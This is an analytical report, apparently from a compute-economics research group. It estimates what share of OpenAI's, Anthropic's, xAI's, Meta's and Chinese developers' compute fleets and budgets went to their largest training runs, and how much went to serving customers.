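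Tom's Hardware estimated that the five agreements in the table would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the providers deliver all the capacity. The SpaceX agreement accounts for about $37 billion of this, which leaves about $66 billion a year that Anthropic can't easily cancel. Payments will be lower at first and grow as more computers arrive.

These contracts fix much of a developer's total spending years before it decides how much compute to devote to its largest training run. Anthropic has promised Google payments until 2033, but nobody knows whether its computers will then be doing one giant training run, many smaller runs or mostly serving customers. Assigning chips to a run will add little to Anthropic's spending, since it has to pay for them anyway, but those chips won't be available for other work. If customers need less compute than Anthropic expected, it could enlarge its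 biggest run without increasing its total spending.

Demand was higher than expected in 2026. Anthropic usually reserves computers 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reported that the company's compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%. That implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion and a third-quarter bill of about $9.8 billion, about half of it for short-term capacity.

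As with the invented developer's newer chips, unequal prices make the run's share of spending differ from its share of hours. If half the money buys chips at twice the usual price, that half provides only a third of the hours. A training run that uses 10% of all the hours, entirely on the cheaper chips, then accounts for 7.5% of spending.

Anthropic's total commitments are an even less suitable denominator. Its amended prospectus put them at $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. The payments extend to 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, so a single run would look tiny next to the total, however much of a year's compute it used.

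### Google and Meta own most of their chips

For a company that uses its own chips, the yearly cost is their depreciation plus electricity, staff and maintenance. This can be much less than capex when capex is growing quickly. Epoch AI says capex at the largest cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year. If a company's chip purchases grow at that rate and it writes them off evenly over five years, each year's depreciation is about 36% of that year's purchases. The largest training run's share of capex would then be about a third of its share of depreciation.

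A company may also own chips that another company uses. Google's cloud business serves outside customers, including Anthropic, and the chips those customers use should not count toward Google DeepMind's fleet. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but it had also signed large contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI expects Meta to use much more compute than it owns as those contracts grow. Meta's yearly compute spending should therefore include its rent as well as the cost of its own chips. The cost of buying the chips it rents from Google remains in Google's capex.

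### SpaceX rents Colossus 1 to a competitor

xAI, the developer of the Grok models and now part of SpaceX, built Colossus 1 to train Grok. The data center in Memphis went into full operation in December 2024, according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*. SpaceX's capex on AI data centers and chips was $12.7 billion in 2025 and another $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* reported.

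In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and later part of the neighboring Colossus 2. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which gives a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and says that Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2. *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the arrangement lets SpaceX "monetize unused compute capacity" and take the capacity back for its own work. Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, said the company would use Colossus for inference.

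Many reports valued Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX at about $45 billion, but either company could give 90 days' notice after the first three months. Anthropic could have left after about six months, having paid at most $7.5 billion. The companies have since enlarged the agreement. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's prospectus gives a price of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. The earliest either company can give notice is January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

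SpaceX's accounts may also explain Anthropic's expensive third quarter. SpaceX received about $5.03 billion that quarter from an unnamed "Customer B", and Bloomberg reported that this customer is Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic spent almost exactly that amount on short-term compute. Neither filing connects the two figures, but the SpaceX rental was probably most of that spending. If so, the same $5 billion is revenue for SpaceX and a compute expense for Anthropic, and SpaceX recorded its capex for the chips in earlier accounts.

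The rental also changes xAI's fleet share. Epoch AI's median estimate was that xAI used about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A run on 150,000 of them would have used 24% of that fleet. Without the 300,000 at Colossus 1, the same run would use 48% of what remained. (xAI has been adding chips at Colossus 2, so its real fleet in 2026 was larger than this.)

### Which denominator to use

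The general rule is to count the chips the developer can assign to its own work and to price those used for the run the same way as the rest. For a capital share, the numerator and denominator should both be purchase prices, even if another company bought the chips.

| Arrangement | Fleet share: divide by | Spending share: divide by | Capital share: divide by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI renting from clouds | The chips it rents and controls | Its cloud bill for the year | The providers' capex on chips for OpenAI, if known |
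| Anthropic using cloud contracts and leases | All the chips available to it under both | Its compute expenses for the year, including interest on the leases | Its own capex plus what the owners paid that year for the chips it rents or leases |
| Google and Meta using their own chips | The chips available to their AI laboratories, including any they rent | Depreciation and running costs of those chips, plus rent | The part of the parent's capex that pays for the laboratory's computers |
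| SpaceX renting out Colossus | The chips it has kept for xAI | Depreciation and running costs of those chips | Its AI capex, without the computers it bought for customers |

When chips change users during a year, an analyst should divide their chip-hours at the date of the change. For 2026, Colossus 1's chip-hours from before the rental began in May count toward xAI's compute, and the rest count toward Anthropic's.

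## How much of a developer's compute spending has gone to its largest run?

The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. The company owned very few AI chips then, so its cloud bill covers almost all the compute it used. Epoch AI estimated that about $500 million of the roughly $7 billion bill paid for the final training runs of all the models OpenAI released. The largest run, for GPT-4.5, probably cost about $400 million, or about 6% of the bill, although it may have used around 30% of OpenAI's chips while it lasted.

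### OpenAI's bill for 2024

The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024 and that journalists later described. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute that year, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute amortized over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, which would mean OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024 and charged half of it to that year. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes research from training, so Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of R&D compute. With inference, the total is $6.8 billion.

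Epoch AI then listed the models that OpenAI released or announced from about the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. This period is a quarter later than the spending period because developers usually release models some months after training them. Besides GPT-4.5, the list includes GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, the video generator Sora Turbo and several reasoning models, such as o1. According to AIgazine, Epoch AI's chart shows $400 million for GPT-4.5, $80 million for the other released models and $4.5 billion for experiments, basic research and unreleased models. The final runs therefore cost $480 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending and 7% of all compute spending.

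GPT-4.5 accounts for five-sixths of that $480 million. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the training compute in FLOP and converted it to dollars. Its range for GPT-4o was 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $14 million to $68 million at $2 per chip-hour and the 41% utilization of Meta's Llama run. Its range for Sora Turbo was 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and even the top would cost only about $140 million.

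### What GPT-4.5 cost

Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips used to train GPT-4.5 than about its FLOP, so it estimated the cost by the simpler method of multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the price per chip-hour. It estimated the cluster's size from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and from another analyst's figure. The run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September.

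| Input | Low | High | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s in the cluster | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Length of the run in days | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |
| Cost of the run | $130 million | $1.19 billion | $390 million |

The last column and the last row are calculated from Epoch AI's ranges. Each middle value is the geometric mean of the low and high values (the square root of their product). The resulting $390 million is close to the $400 million in the chart.

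GPT-4.5's training run is unlikely to have cost as little as $130 million or as much as $1.19 billion, because all three inputs would have to be at the same end of their ranges. Epoch AI's low and high values for each input are 10th and 90th percentiles. If the three errors are independent and each input follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the 10th and 90th percentiles of the cost are about $200 million and $750 million. Even $200 million is more than the highest estimate for Sora Turbo, so GPT-4.5 was almost certainly the largest of the released models.

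The run's $400 million cost is 6% of the $6.8 billion bill. Given the range for the run's cost, the share could be from 3% to 11%. GPT-4.5 took about 8% of R&D compute, with a range of 4% to 15%.

At Llama's utilization, the 185 million chip-hours in the middle column would provide about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly seven times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

### How much of OpenAI's fleet the run used

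Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate, it had about 160,000 at the beginning of May and 278,000 at the end of September, with an average of about 213,000 between those dates. The fleet share of GPT-4.5 follows by division:

63,000 ÷ 213,000 = 30%

This share is calculated from two separate estimates, and nobody has observed it directly. A cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips would be 19% to 47% of the fleet. The fleet's size is also uncertain, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 276,000 to 485,000 chips for the end of 2024. Including that uncertainty widens the range to between 16% and 56%. The share also fell during the run as new chips arrived. A cluster of 63,000 chips would have been about 40% of the fleet in May and 23% in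 September.

These figures assume that every chip in the cluster worked on GPT-4.5 throughout. If OpenAI used some of them for other jobs, or if Microsoft delivered the cluster in stages, the average share was lower.

Using 30% of the fleet for a third of a year would imply a spending share of 10%, rather than 6%. The difference comes from the price of chips. Epoch AI priced GPT-4.5's chips at around $2 an hour, but OpenAI's $6.8 billion bill works out to $3.60 an hour across the about 1.9 billion chip-hours its whole fleet would have provided in 2024.

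The average price may be higher because OpenAI's older A100 chips probably cost more for the same computing speed, and because a cloud bill can include storage and other services. OpenAI may also have had more chips than estimated. Epoch AI based its main estimate on the electrical power that OpenAI disclosed. Its alternative estimate, based on cloud spending, has a median of 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, which would reduce the average price to about $3.10 and the fleet share to 25%.

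If GPT-4.5's chips cost as much per hour as the rest of the fleet's, the run cost about $670 million, or 10% of compute spending, the same as its share of the fleet's chip-hours. The H100s may have been cheaper for their speed than the other chips, so 6% could still be the correct share of spending. But a figure closer to 10% is better for converting the spending share into chips.

### Are the figures for OpenAI reliable?

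The investor documents were partly projections, since the last quarter of 2024 hadn't happened yet. A better source for the company's total costs appeared in June 2026, when Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times independently verified the figures. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on all research and development in 2024, including staff. R&D compute of $5 billion would leave $2.8 billion for everything else, so the projection is at least plausible.

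The audited total doesn't show whether two years was the right amortization period. If OpenAI spread the cost of research compute over four years, it spent $4 billion on that compute in 2024 and $7 billion on R&D compute in total. This could still be consistent with the audited $7.81 billion, because the accounts would record only a quarter of the $4 billion as an expense that year. At the other extreme, the $1 billion may have been all that OpenAI spent on research compute that year.

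The inference figure is also in dispute. All Global News' *OpenAI Microsoft Payment* reported that earlier documents obtained by Zitron imply inference costs of about $3.8 billion in 2024, more than twice the $1.8 billion Epoch AI calculated. But the whole cost of revenue (the cost of providing products to customers) in the audited accounts was $2.65 billion, so the higher figure could be correct only if OpenAI recorded some of its inference under other headings.

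The table shows how these alternatives affect GPT-4.5's share if the run cost $400 million.

| Assumption | R&D compute | All compute | Share of R&D compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute amortized over two years | $5 billion | $6.8 billion | 8% | 6% |
| No amortization beyond the year | $4 billion | $5.8 billion | 10% | 7% |
| Research compute amortized over four years | $7 billion | $8.8 billion | 6% | 5% |
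| Two years, with $3.8 billion of inference | $5 billion | $8.8 billion | 8% | 5% |

The share of all compute stays between 5% and 7%. Uncertainty about what the run itself cost produces a much wider range, 3% to 11%, so better information about the cluster would improve the estimate more than better accounts would.

GPT-4.5's share of OpenAI's R&D would be larger if measured in FLOP instead of spending. Denain and Wu pointed out that experiments waste more chip time than final runs, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much more. If the rest of OpenAI's R&D achieved half of GPT-4.5's utilization, the run would have accounted for about 15% of R&D FLOP, compared with 8% of R&D spending. Its share of the fleet wouldn't change, because a chip waiting for a failed job to restart is still unavailable for other work.

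A harder problem is that the $4.5 billion that didn't go to released models covers both small experiments and any full-size model that OpenAI had trained but hadn't released by March 2025. That money could have paid for 11 more runs as expensive as GPT-4.5. There's no evidence that OpenAI did this, and its chips couldn't have handled many such runs on top of its experiments. But even one abandoned run of that size would have raised the actual share of R&D compute that went to large runs from 8% to 16% without changing the estimate.

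### Two smaller developers

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and published their spending on R&D compute. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. In 2024, OpenAI spent 35 times MiniMax's amount on R&D compute. Denain and Wu compared each Chinese company's spending with the cost of the final runs for the models it released over a year, again starting a quarter later than the spending.

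Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. These percentages cover all of a developer's final runs in the year, so its largest run took a smaller share.

The denominators come from company filings, which makes them more reliable than OpenAI's leaked projections. The numerators are less certain because they depend on guesses about utilization and hourly prices. In each of 50,000 simulations, Denain and Wu drew one utilization for each type of training and one price, then applied them to every model. This gives wider ranges than drawing separate values for each model, which would have let some errors cancel out. The shared draws are sensible because a company that uses its chips inefficiently for one model probably does so for the next.

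One video model, Hailuo 02, has a large effect on MiniMax's result. Denain and Wu roughly estimated its cost at $18 million, which they considered reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%.

The 12.2% figure is too low for MiniMax's work outside Hailuo, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but couldn't remove its experiments from the denominator. If Hailuo's share of R&D compute matched its share of revenue, the corrected figure would be about 18%.

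Hailuo 02 was probably also MiniMax's largest run by cost. At $18 million, it took 13% of the company's R&D compute spending, with a range of 4% to 36% based on the 90% interval for its cost. But Denain and Wu also say that it made up about 40% of MiniMax's spending on final runs, which were 22.6% of R&D compute spending, and that would make its share only 9%. The central estimate is therefore about 9% to 13%, slightly above GPT-4.5's 8%, though the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

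For Z.ai, the study's figure of 12.3% is an upper limit on the central estimate of the largest run's share of R&D compute spending. Even that may be slightly high, because the disclosed spending covers fees to outside providers but omits the cost of equipment that Z.ai owns.

Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the leaders to spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs, since they can copy what has already worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits this, but Z.ai doesn't. They drew no conclusion about the cause because they had only three companies and the ranges were so wide. The study also omits models that a company sold to customers without a public release. Denain and Wu think this matters little, because such models probably needed only a little extra training on top of a released one.

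### xAI and Grok 4

xAI is the most likely place to find a run that used most of a developer's chips. It is a young company that built its fleet around one site, Colossus 1. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, described the site's roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s as a single coherent cluster, the largest fully operational one at the time (leaving Google aside). In principle, xAI could have put almost everything it had into one run.

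xAI also seems to have used a large share of its chips to train an earlier model, Grok 2. It trained Grok 2 in 2024 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle, according to Epoch AI, and the first 100,000 chips at Colossus didn't start work until September of that year. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had 20,000 to 60,000 H100-equivalents outside Colossus at the end of 2024. If the same range applied before Colossus opened, training Grok 2 used between a third and all of xAI's fleet.

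For Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, Epoch AI estimated 246 million H100-hours and a cost of $490 million. Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* notes that this was nine times the cost of Llama 3, which matches the $55 million for Llama's chip-hours. Epoch AI calculated Grok 4's cost in two ways, from rental prices and from depreciation plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. This agreement supports the price of about $2 an hour but not the number of hours, which both calculations share. Epoch AI based the number of hours on vague public statements by xAI and on assumptions about how much more training Grok 4 needed than Grok 3.

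Chip-hours alone don't determine the fleet share. In the first half of 2025, xAI had around 240,000 H100-equivalents, counting Colossus 1's first 200,000 chips and the computers it rented elsewhere. The same 246 million hours could correspond to very different runs:

| Chips used for Grok 4 | Length of the run | Fleet share |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 51 days | 83% |
| 100,000 | 103 days | 42% |
| 70,000 | 146 days | 29% |

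xAI may have used different numbers of chips for pre-training and for reinforcement learning, in which case no single row is right. The first row shows that a share above 80% was physically possible on this cluster. It isn't evidence that xAI did it.

The share of chip-hours is easier to estimate, but it depends on the period. If all of Grok 4's training took place between January and June 2025, it used about 24% of the chip-hours xAI had in those months. By the end of the year, the first part of Colossus 2 was running and xAI had about 635,000 H100-equivalents (the median estimate in Epoch AI's documentation). If xAI's computing capacity grew steadily over the year, Grok 4's training used only about 7% of its chip-hours in 2025. Some of the training may have happened in 2024, which would lower both percentages.

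As a rough check in dollars, SpaceX's filing shows that from 2024 to 2025, depreciation on GPUs rose by $1.67 billion and spending on infrastructure and cloud computing rose by about $1.85 billion. The full cost for 2025 was more than the $3.5 billion sum of these increases, because it also includes the 2024 level of spending. Epoch AI puts xAI's cloud spending at a yearly rate of $300 million to $1 billion at the end of 2024, and estimates that the company recorded about $300 million of depreciation on Colossus that year. Adding these amounts to the increases gives a 2025 total of $4.1 billion to $4.8 billion. The largest run's $490 million is 10% to 12% of that total. This share is approximate because the accounts also include the social network X, which xAI had merged with.

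Grok 4 therefore probably accounted for around a tenth of xAI's compute spending, even though xAI's chips were concentrated at one site. That share isn't much larger than OpenAI's because even a run that uses most of a developer's chips uses them for only part of the year.

The share of capital spending is much higher. Epoch AI estimated that the hardware at Colossus cost over $7 billion as of June 2025. If Grok 4 used the whole cluster, its training hardware cost the equivalent of at least 55% of the $12.7 billion that SpaceX spent on AI data centers and chips in 2025. But xAI had paid for much of the cluster in 2024, when Colossus accounted for $6 billion of capital spending. The hardware cost is about 37% of the two years' combined $18.7 billion.

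### Meta and Llama 3.1

Meta had a far larger fleet and used a small part of it. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the company owned about 829,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and its AI laboratory had about 248,000 of them (90% interval 124,000 to 480,000). Meta needed many of the rest to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which would be 2% of the company's chips at the end of 2024 and 6% of its laboratory's. Both figures understate the run's share, because Meta released the model in July and had fewer chips while training it. There is no estimate of how many chips the laboratory had during training. If its fleet grew as fast as OpenAI's did in 2024, it had about 66,000 H100-equivalents at the start of the year and 128,000 in the middle, and the run used between 12% and 24% of them.

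Under the same growth assumption, Llama's 27.6 million chip-hours were about 2% of the laboratory's total for 2024. Because the size of the fleet is uncertain, the share could be anywhere from 1% to 5%. Even so, the run was one of the largest publicly known at the time, using about twice as many FLOP as GPT-4.

Meta's next project shows why the size of a cluster is weak evidence of the size of a training run. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, about 40% of its estimated fleet, to train its leading models. Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest training run that Meta disclosed in 2025, used 32,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. An estimate based on the largest cluster would therefore have overstated the run's size about threefold.

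Meta never released Behemoth, so it doesn't count as a final training run, and its cost belongs with experiments and other R&D. OpenAI's $4.5 billion could include an unreleased run like this.

### OpenAI after GPT-4.5

No published estimate breaks down OpenAI's 2025 spending as Epoch AI did for 2024, but there is enough information for a rough one. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's cloud spending in 2025 at $16.3 billion, of which about $8 billion was for R&D. The audited accounts suggest that more went to R&D. OpenAI paid Microsoft alone $10.59 billion for research and development that year, according to Zitron, who thinks it was most likely the cost of training models.

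OpenAI's training run for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, was smaller than its run for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI based GPT-5 on a smaller model and put more effort into post-training. New reinforcement learning methods had made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that spent $2 million on post-training with these methods could cut its pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million.

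If GPT-5 cost no more than GPT-4.5's $400 million, it accounted for at most 2.5% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 and at most 5% of its R&D compute spending, or 4% if all of the R&D payment to Microsoft was for compute. Epoch AI's illustrative figure of $22 million would put GPT-5 at about 0.1% of the year's compute spending, but Epoch AI didn't offer it as an estimate for GPT-5. The 2.5% isn't a strict limit, because GPT-5 could have cost more than GPT-4.5. It probably used fewer FLOP, but a larger part of them went to reinforcement learning, where each operation costs more.

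The share also has to be calculated from spending in the year the model was trained, not the year it was released. GPT-4.5's training run took about 6% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Because the model came out in February 2025, an analyst working from release dates might divide its cost by 2025 spending and get 2.5%.

OpenAI thus probably spent a much smaller share of its compute budget on its largest run in 2025 than in 2024, while its total spending on compute more than doubled. Two years of data from one developer are not enough to establish a trend, and Epoch AI expected this decline to be temporary. It predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, because post-training was growing too fast to remain a small part of the total.

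A larger run doesn't guarantee a larger share of spending, though. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. For a run to take 6% of that, the share GPT-4.5 took of 2024 spending, it would have to cost $3 billion, more than seven times as much as GPT-4.5. At $2 per GPU-hour, $3 billion would pay for about 700,000 H100s for three months, equivalent to 40% of the fleet OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

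## How much compute does serving customers take?

Chips that OpenAI is using to serve its users aren't available for training. Epoch AI estimates that serving took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Anthropic reports that at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. Most of the rest paid for training, research and the company's own use of Claude, but Anthropic doesn't say how much it spent on any single training run.

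### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic reports its spending on compute and infrastructure in its prospectus. It separately reports its cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated the other two amounts in the table.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Prospectus |
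| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Prospectus |
| Free access to Claude | At most $119 million | At most $640 million | Journalist's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $1.20 billion | At least $5.93 billion | Journalist's estimate |

Subtracting the serving cost and the cost of free access from the total bill leaves $5.93 billion, or 66%. This is a minimum because both subtracted amounts are maximums. A company's cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute, such as customer support, and free access probably cost much less than the maximum subtracted here.

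Older projections support a low figure for free access. Anthropic expected to keep 50% of its 2025 revenue after server costs for paying users, and 47% after server costs for all users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. The difference is 3% of a projected $4.7 billion in revenue, or about $140 million. That is about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 compute bill, which was $7.3 billion according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

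Internal use is harder to separate from research. When Anthropic's engineers have Claude write code or analyze an experiment, the chips perform inference, but the cost falls under research and development. This spending may be growing. Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Serving paying customers therefore takes at most 27%, but inference of all kinds could take considerably more.

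Serving's share of Anthropic's compute spending has shrunk, from up to 44% in the first half of 2025 to 27% after the end of that year. For all of 2025, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference, which puts inference at 40%. If both the $2.7 billion and the $7.3 billion are right, serving took about 34% in the second half of 2025. But Epoch AI inferred the $2.7 billion from a reported profit margin, and it calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

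These figures may leave out some of the compute used to serve Claude. Hindustan Times reported that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces. The cloud companies run part of that service on their own computers. Epoch AI estimates that including those computers would have added roughly 25% to Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. If the same proportion held for spending in 2026, and none of that added spending was already in Anthropic's cost of revenue, serving would rise from 27% to about 42% of the enlarged total. Anthropic can't train on those computers, so 27% is still the better figure for judging how much it can assign to a training run.

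The expensive short-term capacity made up about half of Anthropic's $9.86 billion bill for the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Anthropic buys such capacity when demand exceeds what it has reserved, so much of it probably went to customers. If all of it did, serving took at least half of the quarter's spending, though a smaller share of the chip-hours. Anthropic expects to use more short-term capacity in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, so the 27% may already be out of date.

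### OpenAI and two Chinese developers

Serving customers took about 26% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Spending on inference then grew faster than spending on research, so the split was roughly even in 2025.

OpenAI's audited accounts point to a smaller share for serving. If all of the $10.59 billion the company paid Microsoft for research and development in 2025 was for compute, R&D accounted for 65% of the year's $16.3 billion and serving for 35%. Cape Fear Advisors adds that Microsoft received close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in total costs that year, or just under $17 billion. That leaves at most $6.4 billion for everything else OpenAI bought from Microsoft, including serving. These payments don't cover OpenAI's other cloud providers, and the R&D payment may include services besides compute. A range of 35% to 50% for serving is consistent with both the estimate and the accounts.

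| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference | Inference as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8 billion to $10.6 billion | $5.7 billion to $8 billion | 35% to 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $3.0 billion, including free access | At most 34% |
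| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

Epoch AI took the MiniMax and Z.ai figures from their listing documents. All six rows leave at least half of the compute for R&D.

These differences have only a modest effect on the largest run's share of spending, which experiments and other research reduce far more. A run that takes 8% of R&D compute, as GPT-4.5 did, would account for 4% of all compute spending at a developer that splits its compute evenly between R&D and serving customers, and 7.6% at one that uses as small a share for serving as Z.ai. At a developer with no customers, it would account for 8%.

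Serving matters more for the fleet share. A developer that needs half its chips for users can't put more than the other half on one run, however briefly. Users also send more requests at some hours than at others, so the developer needs enough chips for the busy hours. (Forecasts that give a single run 80% of a developer's capacity leave no more than 20% for users and everything else.)

How much a developer can spend on R&D compute also depends on the size of its total bill. Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. With an even split between R&D and serving customers, OpenAI would still have had about twice as much to spend on R&D compute in 2025 as Anthropic did.

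### Why the two companies' splits differ

OpenAI's 50% and Anthropic's 27% come from different periods, so comparing them exaggerates the difference. In 2025 serving took about 40% at Anthropic and 35% to 50% at OpenAI, but these estimates are too rough to show which company's share was larger. There is no comparable figure for OpenAI in the first half of 2026. The large fall in Anthropic's share needs explaining, because its revenue grew 14-fold over the same period.

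Anthropic's revenue per dollar of serving cost rose from $1.14 in the first half of 2025 to $6.84 a year later. Cheaper computation per request, higher prices for the same work and a shift toward more expensive models could all have contributed, but the published totals don't show how much each did. According to Sacra, in late 2026 Anthropic charged five times as much per token for Fable 5.1, one of its most capable models, as for Sonnet 5.5. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.) OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue in 2025, or $1.60 to $2.30 for each dollar it spent on inference, about the same as Anthropic's $1.70 for that year.

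Lower prices would not necessarily reverse the trend. Tom's Hardware reported Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut what customers pay per task by about 40% while preserving the company's margins. If so, the compute per task fell by about the same proportion, and customers would have to run two-thirds more tasks to use the same amount of compute. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. That was less than 4% of the third quarter's $17 billion in revenue.

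Free users are a more likely reason for OpenAI to need more inference. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, while about 11,900 large customers provide 74% of Anthropic's revenue. Free users take up chip time and bring in little or no revenue, although OpenAI has begun to test advertising. The share of OpenAI's inference that goes to them is unknown. They don't have to be expensive to serve, since a company can give them smaller models and stricter limits.

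A shortage of compute also held down Anthropic's serving costs. The company says it has always had more demand than compute. It had reserved most of its capacity when it expected fewer customers, so it couldn't serve everyone willing to pay. A lower serving share therefore doesn't imply lower demand.

Anthropic could have served more customers by taking chips from research. At the average of $6.84 in revenue per dollar of compute, shifting $100 million of compute to customers would have brought in about $680 million. The true figure was probably lower, because the most valuable customers were likely to be using Claude already, but the shift would still have been profitable that year unless the figure was very low. By keeping at least two-thirds of its compute for training, research and internal use, Anthropic gave up revenue in 2026 in the hope of having better models later.

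### The argument for an equal split

Ege Erdil's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, published by Epoch AI in 2024, gives a theoretical reason to expect a developer to use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. Erdil began by noting that the two amounts were close at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Developers were training models on about 10 trillion tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, because the computer must also work backward through the model to calculate how to adjust its parameters. Training a model therefore took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens, close to the 36 trillion that OpenAI generated in a year.

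Erdil's explanation is that developers can substitute training compute for serving compute, and vice versa. They can train a smaller model on more text, which takes more compute in training but less for each answer. They can also train a small model on a large model's outputs, which is called distillation. Or they can use less compute in training and make up for it by having the model reason at length, or produce several answers and select the best.

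Suppose that using ten times as much compute for training lets a developer use a tenth as much for inference, with no change in the quality of the answers. A developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference can then switch to 10 units for each, which cuts the total from 101 to 20. Going further, to 100 for training and 1 for inference, would bring the total back to 101. The two amounts always multiply to 100, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal.

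The exchange rate need not be one to one. Let *T* be spending on training and *I* spending on inference, and suppose that multiplying *T* by 10^*β* allows the developer to divide *I* by 10^*α*. If it moves a distance *t* along this trade-off, it pays:

total cost = *T* × 10^(*βt*) + *I* × 10^(−*αt*)

If the current mix is already the cheapest, a tiny move in either direction can't reduce the cost, so the slope at *t* = 0 must be zero. This gives:

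*βT* = *αI*

training's share of the total = *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*)

When *α* = *β*, training's share is one half, as in the example. If ten times as much training cuts inference by a factor of 100, then *β* = 1 and *α* = 2, and training should get two-thirds. The formula works for dollars as well as for arithmetic operations. If an operation costs three times as much in inference as in training and *α* = *β*, the cheapest mix still splits spending equally, but inference gets a third as many operations as training.

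In a 2023 study for Epoch AI, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson measured how far several methods could move compute between training and inference. Erdil's essay reproduces their results in powers of ten. The last column shows what his formula gives for each result.

| Method | Range in training | Range in inference | Cheapest share for training |
|---|---|---|---|
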